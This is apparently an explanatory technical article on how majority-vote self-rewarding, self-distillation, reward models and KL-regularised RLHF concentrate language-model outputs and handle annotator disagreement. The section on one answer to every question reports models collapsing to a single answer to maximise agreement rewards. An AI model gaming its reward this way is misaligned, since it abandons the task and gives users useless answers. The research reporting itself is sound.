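Sampling error can also turn a question like A into one like B. With 64 samples, the rival would win the first vote about one time in six. In this example, the update after such a vote would put the rival ahead, 46% to 31%. Real updates are smaller, so a single bad vote does less harm.

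He and colleagues proved that the model converges on its initial majority answer if that answer stays the majority and every update makes it more probable. Different responses that reach this answer keep their relative proportions, so in theory the model stops giving other answers but keeps its variety of ways to reach the majority one.

How often questions resemble B depends on their difficulty. Wu, Tan and colleagues report in *Beyond Majority Voting* that correct solutions to complex reasoning problems are often in the minority.

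The proof treats each question separately, but in practice training on one question changes the answers to others. A study by He and colleagues showed this with a related method that rewards confidence instead of agreement. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 25 problems, one at a time, and its preferred answer switched between right and wrong on only three. But training on six problems where the method mostly rewarded wrong answers still led the model to solve two unseen problems that it had got wrong before. This transfer may explain how a model trained with TTRL can become more accurate than its initial majority vote.

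### When training collapses

The early gains can disappear in longer runs. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems with a majority reward. At first, it matched or beat a model trained on the true answers. Its accuracy then fell while its reward kept rising. Adjusting the settings delayed the decline, but even the most stable run collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

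In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether wrong labels cause the collapse. In experiments with three Qwen3 models, pseudo-label accuracy declined before performance dropped sharply. When the team removed the questions with wrong pseudo-labels, training became stable. Identifying those questions requires the true answers, so this test was only diagnostic. For practical use, the team trained small classifiers to predict which labels are unreliable and most worth correcting. With true answers for 20% of the questions, this method consistently outperformed TTRL.

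He and colleagues found that training on small datasets avoided collapse, even when all the initial majority answers were wrong, and they recommend test-time training as a safe use of the method. But Wang, Wang and colleagues report a counterexample on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. As Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on them, agreement among its responses approached 100%, while the accuracy of its pseudo-labels stayed near zero. The model's accuracy eventually fell to zero. A small dataset is therefore not enough to prevent collapse when a model knows too little about the questions.

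The same team ran TTRL on 30 combinations of model and benchmark and recorded the final accuracy instead of the best score during training. TTRL finished above the untrained model in 23 cases, finished below it in four and collapsed in three. The largest of the four declines was from 39.5% to 10.9%, for the 1.5B model on a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions.

### Weak majorities and SCRL

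Zuo and colleagues suggest a reason why TTRL often works despite many wrong labels. Early in training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the pseudo-labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were. The untrained model's most common answer made up only 16.6% of its responses on average. If that answer is wrong, most of the other responses are wrong too, and they correctly receive a reward of 0 because they don't match it.

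The 92% figure is less reassuring than it looks because it includes those zeros. When the pseudo-label is wrong, every response that earns a 1 is also wrong.

*What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows that GRPO makes this problem worse. If a fraction f of the responses earn a reward of 1, GRPO's normalisation gives each of them a training weight of √((1 − f)/f), so smaller majorities get more weight per response. A response in a 90% majority gets a weight of 0.33, while one in a 16.6% majority gets 2.2.

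The method, selective-complementary reinforcement learning (SCRL), accepts the leading answer as a positive pseudo-label only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. It also penalises an answer if fewer than 12.5% of the responses give it and the model's token-by-token uncertainty when writing those responses was at least average. The uncertainty condition is meant to protect rare correct answers. Rewards for accepted answers grow with their share of the vote.

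In the worked example, SCRL would initially accept no positive label for either question, because the top answer to each leads by only 10 points. This would protect the right answer to B, but it would also keep training from reinforcing the right answer to A. If a wrong answer had 80% of the votes, SCRL would accept it.

With 32 responses per question, SCRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy over five benchmarks from 23.6% to 49.3%, while TTRL raised it to 41.6%. Most of the difference came from Minerva, a set of physics-based problems on which TTRL became unstable. Without Minerva, SCRL's lead shrinks from 7.7 points to 2.8.

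Yan and colleagues measured the loss of alternatives more directly. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on AIME 2025 and tested it on other benchmarks, counting how often a single response was right and how often at least one of 16 was.

| Benchmark and measure | Untrained | TTRL | SCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC, one response | 23.2% | 27.3% | 27.5% |
| AMC, best of 16 | 67.5% | 54.2% | 60.2% |
| MATH-500, one response | 50.0% | 58.5% | 65.1% |
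| MATH-500, best of 16 | 86.4% | 84.8% | 87.0% |

As in the worked example, TTRL improved the typical response on AMC but reduced the number of problems the model could solve in 16 attempts. SCRL prevented about half of that drop. On MATH-500, TTRL caused a much smaller drop.

SCRL's strictness can also lower accuracy. On Minerva, Qwen2.5-3B scored 29.5% with SCRL and 31.6% with TTRL. Yan and colleagues think that rounding differences and equivalent formulas split the votes for correct answers, leaving too few positive labels. Voting by similarity could combine such answers, but might also combine answers that really differ.

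A majority label causes a different problem when a question has several correct answers. If a question asks for any whole number that satisfies an equation and three numbers do, TTRL rewards the one the model gives most often and treats the other two as mistakes. *MS-TTRL* (2026) studies this setting and observes that most existing methods still depend on how often an answer appears, even when they add safeguards against wrong labels.

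### One answer to every question

A model can also maximise agreement by ignoring the question. If it always answers 7, every vote is unanimous and every response earns the full reward. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this form of mode collapse in models trained on majority votes. As accuracy fell, the number of distinct answers in each batch dropped rapidly, until the models gave the same answer across different batches of problems.

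The team thinks this happens because training directly raises the probability of the few tokens that make up the final answer, which is an easier way to increase agreement than improving the reasoning. Their method, OM-GRPO, still uses the final answers to calculate the rewards, but it masks the tokens inside the answer box so that they have no effect on the update. Training can then make an answer more common only by changing the reasoning that precedes it.

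OM-GRPO also replaces the all-or-nothing vote with a reward equal to each answer's share of the responses. To estimate these shares more reliably, the model reads pairs of its own solutions and writes a short final answer after each comparison. These extra answers count in the vote, but the model doesn't train on them.

Ye and colleagues trained three models on 7,500 MATH problems and averaged their scores over nine benchmarks of mathematics, coding, instruction following and general knowledge.

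| Model | Untrained | Majority vote | OM-GRPO | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 23.96 | 32.64 | 35.19 | 35.55 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28.01 | 30.92 | 31.21 | 31.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.48 | 41.42 | 43.25 | 43.90 |

OM-GRPO scored within a point of training on true answers in every case. Its lead over majority voting was small for Llama, but the comparison favored the older methods because, if one of them collapsed, the team used its best checkpoint. They chose that checkpoint using labelled validation problems, which a developer without answers wouldn't have. In a separate test-time training experiment, OM-GRPO beat majority voting by 4.24 points.

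Masking doesn't correct a wrong majority, since reasoning that leads to a common wrong answer still earns a high reward. It may also remove only part of the shortcut, because a model often states its answer in the reasoning before repeating it in the box.

### Self-distillation from correct examples

Correct labels prevent a model from learning a wrong consensus, but its responses can still become less varied when it learns from its own typical ones. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) studies a method in which one model acts as both student and teacher. The student writes several responses, and a checker identifies the correct ones. The teacher, a slowly updated copy of the student, sees one of these as a demonstration. Training then moves the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's.

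The demonstration is drawn from the correct responses, so it is usually a common kind of solution. It makes the teacher assign higher probability to similar solutions and lower probability to unusual ones, even when they are correct.

Nicolicioiu and colleagues derived the policy that this training favors when a KL penalty of weight β also holds the model near its starting point. The starting probability of each response y is multiplied by

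exp(average of log[P(y given the demonstration) / P(y)] / (1 + β))

and the results are rescaled to sum to one. The average is over possible demonstrations. Standard reinforcement learning with a KL penalty leaves the ratio between equally rewarded responses unchanged.

Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra in 30% of its responses and by geometry in 10%, and both solutions are correct. Three-quarters of the demonstrations then use algebra. If a demonstration doubles the probability of its own method and halves that of the other, the formula with β = 0 increases the ratio of algebra to geometry from 3:1 to 6:1. Demonstrations in the next round are even more likely to use algebra, and if they have the same effect on the teacher, the ratio rises to about 16:1. Reinforcement learning with equal rewards would, in theory, keep the ratio at 3:1.

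In a simple simulation with two equally rewarded groups of actions, self-distillation collapsed to one group at every KL weight tested. GRPO kept both groups whenever it had a KL penalty.

The team then trained Qwen3-1.7B to find paths through graphs whose nodes were named after things such as birds and fruits. Each graph had several valid routes, each through a different category, and some were shorter and therefore easier. On single attempts, the self-distilled model was accurate and scored highest on larger graphs, but additional attempts solved few new problems. Across 64 responses per graph, it used fewer categories than the model trained with GRPO. It also failed completely on a test set that removed some routes, so that a model needed to have learned alternatives.

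The result was similar on four sets of multiple-choice science questions. Self-distillation was more accurate than GRPO on a single attempt, but its success rate levelled off quickly as the number of attempts increased to 16.

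## What does a reward model learn when annotators disagree?

RLHF averages people's judgments rather than a model's own answers. The reward model normally has no information about which annotator made each comparison. When annotators want different things, the reward model still gives each response a single score, and the fitting procedure determines how much each view counts.

### The Bradley–Terry model and the Borda count

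Reward models usually assume that response A beats response B with probability σ(r_A − r_B), which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. Under this model, equal rewards mean an even split of judgments, a lead of 1 means 73% favor A, and a lead of 3 means 95% do. Training adjusts the rewards to minimize the log loss, −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected), over all the comparisons.

This model treats disagreement as random error around one shared scale of quality. When annotators actually want different things, the fitted rewards rank responses by Borda count. The proof of this in *Distributional Preference Learning* assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any response any score.

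*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short version of the argument. At the best fit, no small change to one response's reward can reduce the loss, so each response's average predicted win rate must equal its average actual win rate. Since the predicted rate rises with the reward, responses that win more often must have higher rewards. Ernst Zermelo published the underlying equation in a 1929 paper on scoring tournaments.

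### Five voters and three colours

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the result with five people choosing a favourite colour. Two rank red first, green second and blue third. The other three rank blue first, red second and green third. The last column below shows the win rates that a Bradley–Terry model predicts when fitted to these votes.

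| Comparison | Votes | Actual win rate of the first colour | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red against green | 5–0 | 100% | 82% |
| Red against blue | 2–3 | 40% | 58% |
| Blue against green | 3–2 | 60% | 78% |

Red wins 7 votes across its two comparisons, blue 6 and green 2. The reward model therefore scores red highest and predicts that red would beat blue, although three of the five people put blue first. Red is a compromise that nobody ranks last, while two people rank blue last.

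With only red and blue, blue wins 3–2 under Borda count, which always agrees with the majority when there are two options. Adding green reverses the result, even though nobody ranks green first, because all five people prefer red to green and only three prefer blue to green.

The frequency of green in the data also affects the ranking. If red and blue are equally common among the candidates, red outscores blue only when green makes up more than a fifth of all candidates. In RLHF, the candidates usually come from a language model, which may write many paraphrases of one answer and few of another. The ranking can then depend on the number of paraphrases as well as on what people prefer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses that are similar to many others, but it needs a reliable measure of similarity, and ordinary embeddings can place opposite opinions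 close together.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues reproduced the colour reversal with a real language model, Gemma 2 2B. They generated 2,048 comparisons from the five rankings, trained a reward model on them, and optimised the language model against it without a KL penalty. The optimised model answered blue almost every time when red and blue were the only options, and red almost every time when green was also available.

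Many developers clean their data by collecting several judgments of each pair and keeping only the majority's choice, which would change the winner again here. Halpern and colleagues note that Bradley–Terry training then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. Blue wins two contests and red wins one, so blue comes first.

Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If two of blue's three supporters falsely placed red last, red's score would fall from 7 to 5 and blue would win with 6.

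### Strength of preference

A comparison records which response someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. *Distributional Preference Learning* gives the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of them prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant makes the answer one unit worse for each of the 80% who don't need it and ten units better for each of the other 20%. Including it would raise the average benefit by 1.2 units, but 80% of users prefer the answer without it, so the reward model learns to score that answer higher.

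Borda count doesn't always favor a compromise. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, construct a case with three strategies for answering three questions and treat each question as a voter. One strategy comes second on every question and has the highest total value, but Borda count selects another that comes first on two questions and last on the third.

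More data cannot solve this problem. Zhao and colleagues treat post-training as learning which of a model's existing strategies to use for each question. They prove that for any training algorithm that uses only rankings, there is some objective on which the trained model falls far short of the best achievable result, even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. In the worst case, it falls short by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies.

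*Distributional Preference Learning* proves that Borda count ranks responses by their average benefit if the disagreement behaves like independent random error of the same kind for every response. Pooling judgements is therefore reasonable when annotators share a goal and sometimes make mistakes. Ignoring strength of preference can also be useful, because otherwise a small group with extreme preferences could decide the outcome.

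Real reward models don't satisfy the theorem's conditions exactly. They have to score responses outside their training data, so all their scores depend on shared parameters. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that, because of this, a simple linear reward model can rank one response above another even when every annotator prefers the second. A reward model restricted in this way could in principle rank green above red.

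### How much disagreement is noise?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual judgments behind two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, each judged by four annotators. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five annotators scoring each response from 1 to 5. They called a pair divided if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divided.

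To find out why, the researchers read samples of the divided pairs and sorted the disagreements into ten categories of cause, allowing more than one per disagreement. More than 75% involved individual taste or an unclear prompt. Length was the most common cause, playing a part in 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Errors in the responses played a part in 14% and 24%, respectively.

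These results suggest that most disagreement was not due to careless work. But a plausible reason for disagreeing does not prove that an annotator would make the same choice again. Testing that would require repeated judgments by the same people. Many of the disagreements were about length or formatting, so the 39% figure does not measure conflict over moral or political values.

Reward models mostly failed to detect these disputes. On HelpSteer2, a model trained to predict the annotators' combined scores rated the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a winner. The average gap was 1.22 points for all divided pairs and 1.34 for those with strong preferences on both sides. It was only 0.86 when most annotators called the pair a tie, so the model favoured one response more strongly in disputed pairs than in ties.

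If a reward model captured disagreement, the scores it gives the two responses in a pair should be closer together when annotators dispute which is better. Zhang and colleagues tested whether small gaps between scores identified pairs with strong preferences on both sides. They measured the chance that a random disputed pair had a smaller gap than a random undisputed one, so guessing gives 0.5. Every ordinary reward model scored below that, between 0.40 and 0.494. Training on every annotator's judgment instead of the majority's did not fix this.

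The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't require such confidence. If half of the annotators prefer each response and training keeps all their judgments, equal rewards fit that pair best. Equal rewards would also fit best if the annotators had no preference, so a single number per response can't distinguish indifference from strong disagreement.

Language models that act as judges have a similar problem. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested on MultiPref picked a winner about as often when annotators disagreed (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%). When annotators disagreed about whether the assistant should refuse a request, the judge usually preferred the response that complied. Replacing human annotators with such a judge would hide their disagreement.

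### Prompts with several acceptable answers

An annotator who must choose between two responses has to pick a winner even if they would accept both. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or unacceptable. The final dataset contained 107 prompts, many on sensitive subjects such as religion and language, and three participants judged the responses to each.

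For example, Malaysia's independence can be dated to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia itself was formed. If the training target keeps only the more popular answer, the other would count as wrong.

At least two of the three participants accepted more than one response on 79% of the prompts, and all three did on 21.5%. On 41% of the prompts, two or more responses tied for the most support, so a rule that selects one winner would have to break the tie.

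The 79% figure is close to what random acceptance would produce. Participants accepted 65% of all the responses they judged. If each participant had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of the prompts would have had two or more majority-approved responses, and about 18% would have had two or more unanimous ones. The totals therefore don't show that the accepted responses represented distinct cultural perspectives. The participants' written reasons are better evidence for that. For example, on a question about using Malay in a private company, some participants valued an answer because it explained the tension between national identity and business practice.

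Chua and colleagues show that a developer who collects only forced choices never learns which losing answers people would have accepted. They did not train a reward model, which could in principle give two acceptable answers the same score. Whether both answers survived would then depend on the later optimisation.

### Predicting a spread of scores

Distributional preference learning, the method that gives *Distributional Preference Learning* its title, predicts a range of scores for each response. In its simplest version, the reward model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the chance that A beats B is

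Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, another function that turns any number into a probability. The spread is meant to reflect disagreement, so it need not disappear as the dataset grows. Another version predicts a probability for each of several possible scores.

The researchers tested the method on a dataset in which half of the comparisons were judged on helpfulness and half on avoiding harm. The reward model was not given labels showing which was which. They measured the share of variation in scores that came from differences between responses rather than from the spread within each response's scores. This share was 0.89 for a model trained only on the helpfulness data, 0.77 for one trained only on the harm data, and 0.53 for one trained on both, so the method detected the conflict without those labels.

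A developer can use the spread to penalise disputed responses, for example by ranking each response by the first percentile of its predicted scores. In the experiment, this made the reward model less likely to prefer harmful answers. Without this step, the distributional models did somewhat worse than the standard one on the same safety test. On ordinary helpfulness comparisons, the two cautious versions were slightly less accurate than the standard reward model, scoring 66.4% and 66.2% compared with 68.2%.

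The method did worse on natural disagreements between annotators. Zhang and colleagues compared it with standard training and with their own distributional models, using the detection score described above.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
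| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and spread, original method | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and spread, revised method | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Probabilities for scores 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The original method detected some disputes but lost 11 to 13 points of accuracy. The revised version also learns from ties and from the difference between slight and strong preferences, and it accounts for people's tendency to judge similar responses alike. These changes eliminated the accuracy loss, but the revised version's detection scores of 0.615 and 0.582 are still much closer to what guessing would score than to a perfect 1.

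Detecting that annotators disagree doesn't determine how the language model should respond. In the colour example, suppose a first choice is worth 2 points, a second choice 1 and a last choice 0. Red's scores range from 1 to 2 and blue's from 0 to 2. A cautious rule that compares the low ends of these ranges would favour red even more strongly than Borda count does. Penalising spread can therefore make a model more likely to choose the compromise over an answer that many people love and others dislike.

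### Protecting the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu et al., 2024) proposes learning a separate reward model for each group of annotators. It begins with what it calls an impossibility result for RLHF with a single reward. A single Bradley–Terry model learns an average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the data. The paper measures how much reward a group loses when the language model is trained with this single reward model rather than only for that group.

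Under assumptions that include linear rewards, this loss is at least a constant times

ε(1 − η) / β²

where η is the group's share of the data, ε measures how far its preferences stand apart from those of the other groups, and β is the weight of the KL penalty. The bound is larger for small groups and for groups with unusual preferences.

"Impossibility" here means that one averaged reward cannot give a distinctive group its ideal model. But when groups have different ideal models, no shared model can be ideal for all of them, however many reward models guided its training. MaxMin-RLHF can only distribute the loss differently. It works as follows:

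1. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each.
2. The algorithm assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices.
3. It retrains each reward model on the annotators assigned to it, then repeats the assignment until the groups stabilise.
4. At each step of reinforcement learning, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the language model to improve that group's result.

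The first experiment used film reviews. A simulated 80% majority wanted positive text, and a 20% minority wanted short text. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones. The conflict was easy to resolve because one review could satisfy both groups.

A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. The table gives results for one pair of simulated groups. Group B's share of the annotators shrinks with each row. Reward accuracy is how often the reward model predicted a group's choices. The win rate compares the trained language model with the original, so 50% means no improvement.

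| Training | Reward accuracy, group A | Reward accuracy, group B | Win rate, group A | Win rate, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

Once group A outnumbered group B by two to one, the single reward model predicted group B's choices slightly worse than guessing. A language model trained against it served group B worse than the original model did. MaxMin-RLHF improved results across the two groups, with almost no loss for group A. It also had the highest average win rate in both of the other pairs of groups tested.

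The clustering experiment used evenly divided annotators, so the fairest comparison is with the 1:1 row, where MaxMin-RLHF's lead for group B is eight points. The evaluation had only 50 prompts, so one changed result moves a win rate by about two points. The algorithm assigned all the users to the right groups after four rounds, but the number of groups was set to two in advance. The simulation also gave the groups deliberately different preferences, and real annotators may not divide so clearly.

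A group's size has no direct effect on the final objective. With the 2, 1 and 0 points from the colour example and no KL penalty, the worse-off group's score is highest when the model answers red two-thirds of the time and blue one-third. Each group then averages 1.33 points. These proportions would be the same if blue had 99 supporters and red had one, so the result depends heavily on how the groups are defined.

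Comparing the groups' rewards also requires a common scale. Adding 5 to all of one group's rewards leaves every Bradley–Terry prediction unchanged but can change which group looks worst off. Pairwise choices alone don't determine how to align the scales, so the developer has to decide.

The method also needs more than one comparison from each annotator. Halpern and colleagues explain that a single comparison per annotator cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two responses from one that is bitterly and evenly divided, because both produce a 50/50 split. Under certain assumptions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the different types of preference in the population.

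The language model may still learn to give only one response to each prompt, even with accurate reward models for every group. Chua and colleagues raise this objection to MaxMin-RLHF and to personalised reward models. Protecting the worst-off group can preserve several answers, as in the colour example, but it can also lead to one answer that every group tolerates.

### Choosing by lottery

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose dropping the single score and working directly with the results of pairwise votes. They aim for a maximal lottery, a set of probabilities for the possible responses that no other set beats. One set beats another if, over repeated draws of one response from each, its response wins the vote more often than it loses.

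Finding a maximal lottery means solving a two-player game. Each player picks a response, and a player's payoff is the margin of votes for their response over the other. Nash learning from human feedback, a family of training methods, moves toward the solution by training a language model against versions of itself. Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that these methods lead to a maximal lottery if people who are indifferent between two responses choose at random.

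In the five-voter example, blue beats red 3–2 and green 3–2. A lottery that sometimes picked red or green would lose on average to one that always picked blue, so the only maximal lottery always picks blue. The same is true whenever one option beats every other by any margin, even 51 to 49.

Respecting the majority is therefore different from representing people in proportion to their numbers. One proportional method, called random dictatorship, picks a voter at random and returns that person's favourite. It gives very different results from majority rule for the same five people.

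| Rule | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count (standard Bradley–Terry) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Copeland rule (majority-vote labels) | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Best result for the worst-off group | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Maximal lottery | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Random dictatorship | 40% | 60% | 0% |

Maura-Rivero and colleagues compare a language model before fine-tuning to a random dictatorship in which people who wrote more of the training text have more votes. Replacing standard RLHF with a maximal lottery would change which colour wins in this example, but it would not bring back red, which 40% of people prefer.

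The lottery makes a difference when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose three people rank the colours red–blue–green, green–red–blue and blue–green–red. Red beats blue, blue beats green and green beats red, each by two votes to one. In the Gemma experiment, training towards a maximal lottery produced each colour about a third of the time, while standard RLHF settled on green. The lottery method also chose blue in the original example, whether or not green was an option.

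These tests had only two or three possible answers, and the lottery method could look up the exact vote shares in the dataset. An open-ended prompt has a huge number of possible responses, so training needs a model that predicts which response people would choose in pairs it has never seen. No single response is likely to beat all the others, either. Maura-Rivero and colleagues suggest that it would be enough for the language model to choose from a group of responses that each win a majority against every response outside it.

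Removing the single score doesn't solve every problem with paraphrases. Adding an exact copy of a response doesn't change how the lottery chooses between different answers, but Halpern and colleagues note that adding a nearly identical one can.

Maximal lotteries also have a better worst case than Borda count. Halpern and colleagues describe a result for annotators who choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, each with their own rewards between 0 and 1. It concerns the ratio of the highest average reward any policy could achieve to the average reward a given method achieves, so a lower ratio is better. Let k measure how consistently annotators choose the response they value more. When k is large, the worst-case ratio is about k/2 for a maximal lottery and at least about k for Borda count. No method that sees one comparison per annotator can guarantee a ratio lower than about k/2. Because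 this guarantee concerns the average across all annotators, a maximal lottery can meet it and still never choose a large minority's favourite.

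## Why does training turn a majority preference into a near-certain output?

A language model can give the majority's answer almost every time even if the reward model used to train it measures a population's preferences perfectly. If 80% of people prefer one of two answers, RLHF at common settings trains the model toward giving that answer in 99.9999% of responses. This follows from the objective that RLHF and DPO share.

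### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, let π(y) be the trained model's probability of response y, and π_ref(y) the reference model's. The objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

where the sums run over all possible responses. The exact solution, from which DPO starts, is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why this is the optimum, solve it for r(y) and substitute the result into the objective, which gives

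J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Training cannot change the first term. The KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimum. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, recommends viewing this kind of training as matching a target distribution. The variety of a perfectly trained model's answers then depends on the shape of π*.

For two answers A and B, the Bradley–Terry model sets the reward gap to log[p/(1 − p)], where p is the share of judgments that favour A. Substituting this gap gives

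π*(A)/π*(B) = [π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] × [p/(1 − p)]^(1/β)

Each answer's probability is therefore proportional to (its reference probability) × (its share of the preferences)^(1/β). Slocum and colleagues, who derived this result, say β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power is between 10 and 100. The table shows how often the optimal model gives the majority's answer if the reference model gives both answers equally often.

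| Preferences | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60/40 | 60% | 98% | Over 99.9999% |
| 80/20 | 80% | 99.9999% | Over 99.9999% |

The same happens with more than two answers. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a question about the best way to reduce income inequality, on which opinion splits 55%, 20%, 15% and 10%. If the reference model gave each answer equal probability and β were 0.1, the most popular answer would make up 99.996% of responses.

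That calculation assumes a Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences. If it doesn't, training amplifies the Borda count winner, which may not be the majority's favourite. In the five-voter colour example, the optimal model at β = 0.1 would answer red about 95% of the time, even though three of the five voters put blue first.

Xiao, Li and colleagues had earlier called the extreme case "preference collapse" in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024). They stressed that it can occur even with a perfect reward model, so collecting better preference data would not prevent it.

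### A probability above zero can still be negligible

One objection is that training with a KL penalty never removes an answer completely. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, prove this for a model that learns to write convincing errors in mathematical reasoning. If the reference model gives every output some probability, so does π*, because an exponential is always positive. They conclude that the penalty prevents mode collapse.

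The proof is correct, but it doesn't guarantee a useful minimum probability for the minority's answer. With an 80/20 split and β = 0.1, that answer has a probability of about one in a million. A user who asked the question 1,000 times would have a 0.1% chance of seeing it. At β = 0.01, the probability is below one in 10⁶⁰. Juneja and colleagues themselves note that the optimum concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs as the penalty's weight, β, approaches zero.

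### Reward gaps and the reference model's bias

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to rewards of any kind, including those that don't come from human preferences, and identifies two causes of concentrated outputs.

First, the probability ratio between two responses grows exponentially with the gap in their rewards. If the reference model gives both responses equally often, their probability ratio in the target distribution is exp(reward gap/β). At β = 0.001, which the team describes as a common setting, a gap of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring response about 10⁴³ times as likely. A gap that small could easily come from an error in the reward model.

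Second, equal rewards leave the reference model's bias in place. In the earlier example of a problem with two correct solutions, lowering β makes wrong answers rarer, but the ratio of algebra to geometry stays at 3:1 for every value of β.

When the rewards and reference probabilities both differ, β determines which matters more. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A, but the reference model gives A 10% of the time and B 90%. A becomes the more common answer only when β is below about 0.18. At β = 0.1, A makes up 86.5% of responses. If only 51% of people preferred A, B would still make up 85.8% of responses at the same β. The KL penalty can therefore also preserve a minority's answer when the reference model already favours it.

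GX-Chen and colleagues checked this prediction in a small simulation with two high-scoring groups of outputs. The formula predicted that the model's preference would switch from one group to the other at β = 0.132, and the switch occurred between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

### Why developers use a low β

Setting β to 1 would remove the amplification but would also weaken the pressure against bad responses. Suppose a prompt has one good response and 1,000 poor ones, all equally likely under the reference model, and the good response wins 99% of its comparisons with each poor one. At β = 1, the optimal model would give the good response only 9% of the time. At β = 0.1, it would give the good response almost every time.

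Amplifying the majority also makes sense when disagreement comes from mistakes. If ten independent judges are each right 60% of the time and all choose the same answer, the odds that they are right are 1.5¹⁰ to 1, a probability of about 98%. Training at β = 0.1 turns a 60/40 split into the same odds. This amounts to treating the split as very strong evidence about which answer is correct.

Slocum and colleagues concede this point. In the preference dataset for their chat experiments, annotators disagreed about 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement may be random error. Overweighting the majority would then remove noise, as a vote does, but the KL objective applies the same exponent to errors and to real differences of opinion.

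### Reversing the direction of the penalty

KL divergence is not symmetric. The usual penalty, reverse KL, averages over the trained model's responses. Forward KL averages over the reference model's, so it penalises the trained model for dropping answers that the reference model gives.

Statisticians often call reverse KL "mode seeking" and forward KL "mass covering". If someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks, reverse KL places the curve over one peak, while forward KL stretches it across both. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this contrast depends on a single bell curve being too simple to fit both peaks. A flexible model can match the whole target distribution with either form of KL.

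Changing the penalty in reinforcement learning also changes the target itself. With a forward KL penalty, the optimum is

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a constant, higher than any reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. When two rewards are equal, this again leaves the ratio between the responses unchanged. When they differ, the result is less extreme but still lopsided. With an even reference model, an 80/20 split becomes 96.5/3.5 at β = 0.1 and 99.6/0.4 at β = 0.01. A 51/49 split becomes 89/11 at β = 0.01. Xiao and colleagues also found that replacing KL with other measures of divergence from the same broad family does not remove the bias.

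Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Choice of Divergence* that the penalty does matter. In experiments on mathematics and writing database queries, their alternative penalties improved both single-attempt accuracy and the chance of success over several attempts.

The two positions are compatible, because a model in training may not reach its target. Suppose the reference model gives two correct answers equally often. The target keeps this even split under both penalties, but they differ in how heavily they penalize departures from it. Dropping one answer completely adds a penalty of β log 2 under reverse KL, which is only 0.07 at β = 0.1, and an infinite penalty under forward KL.

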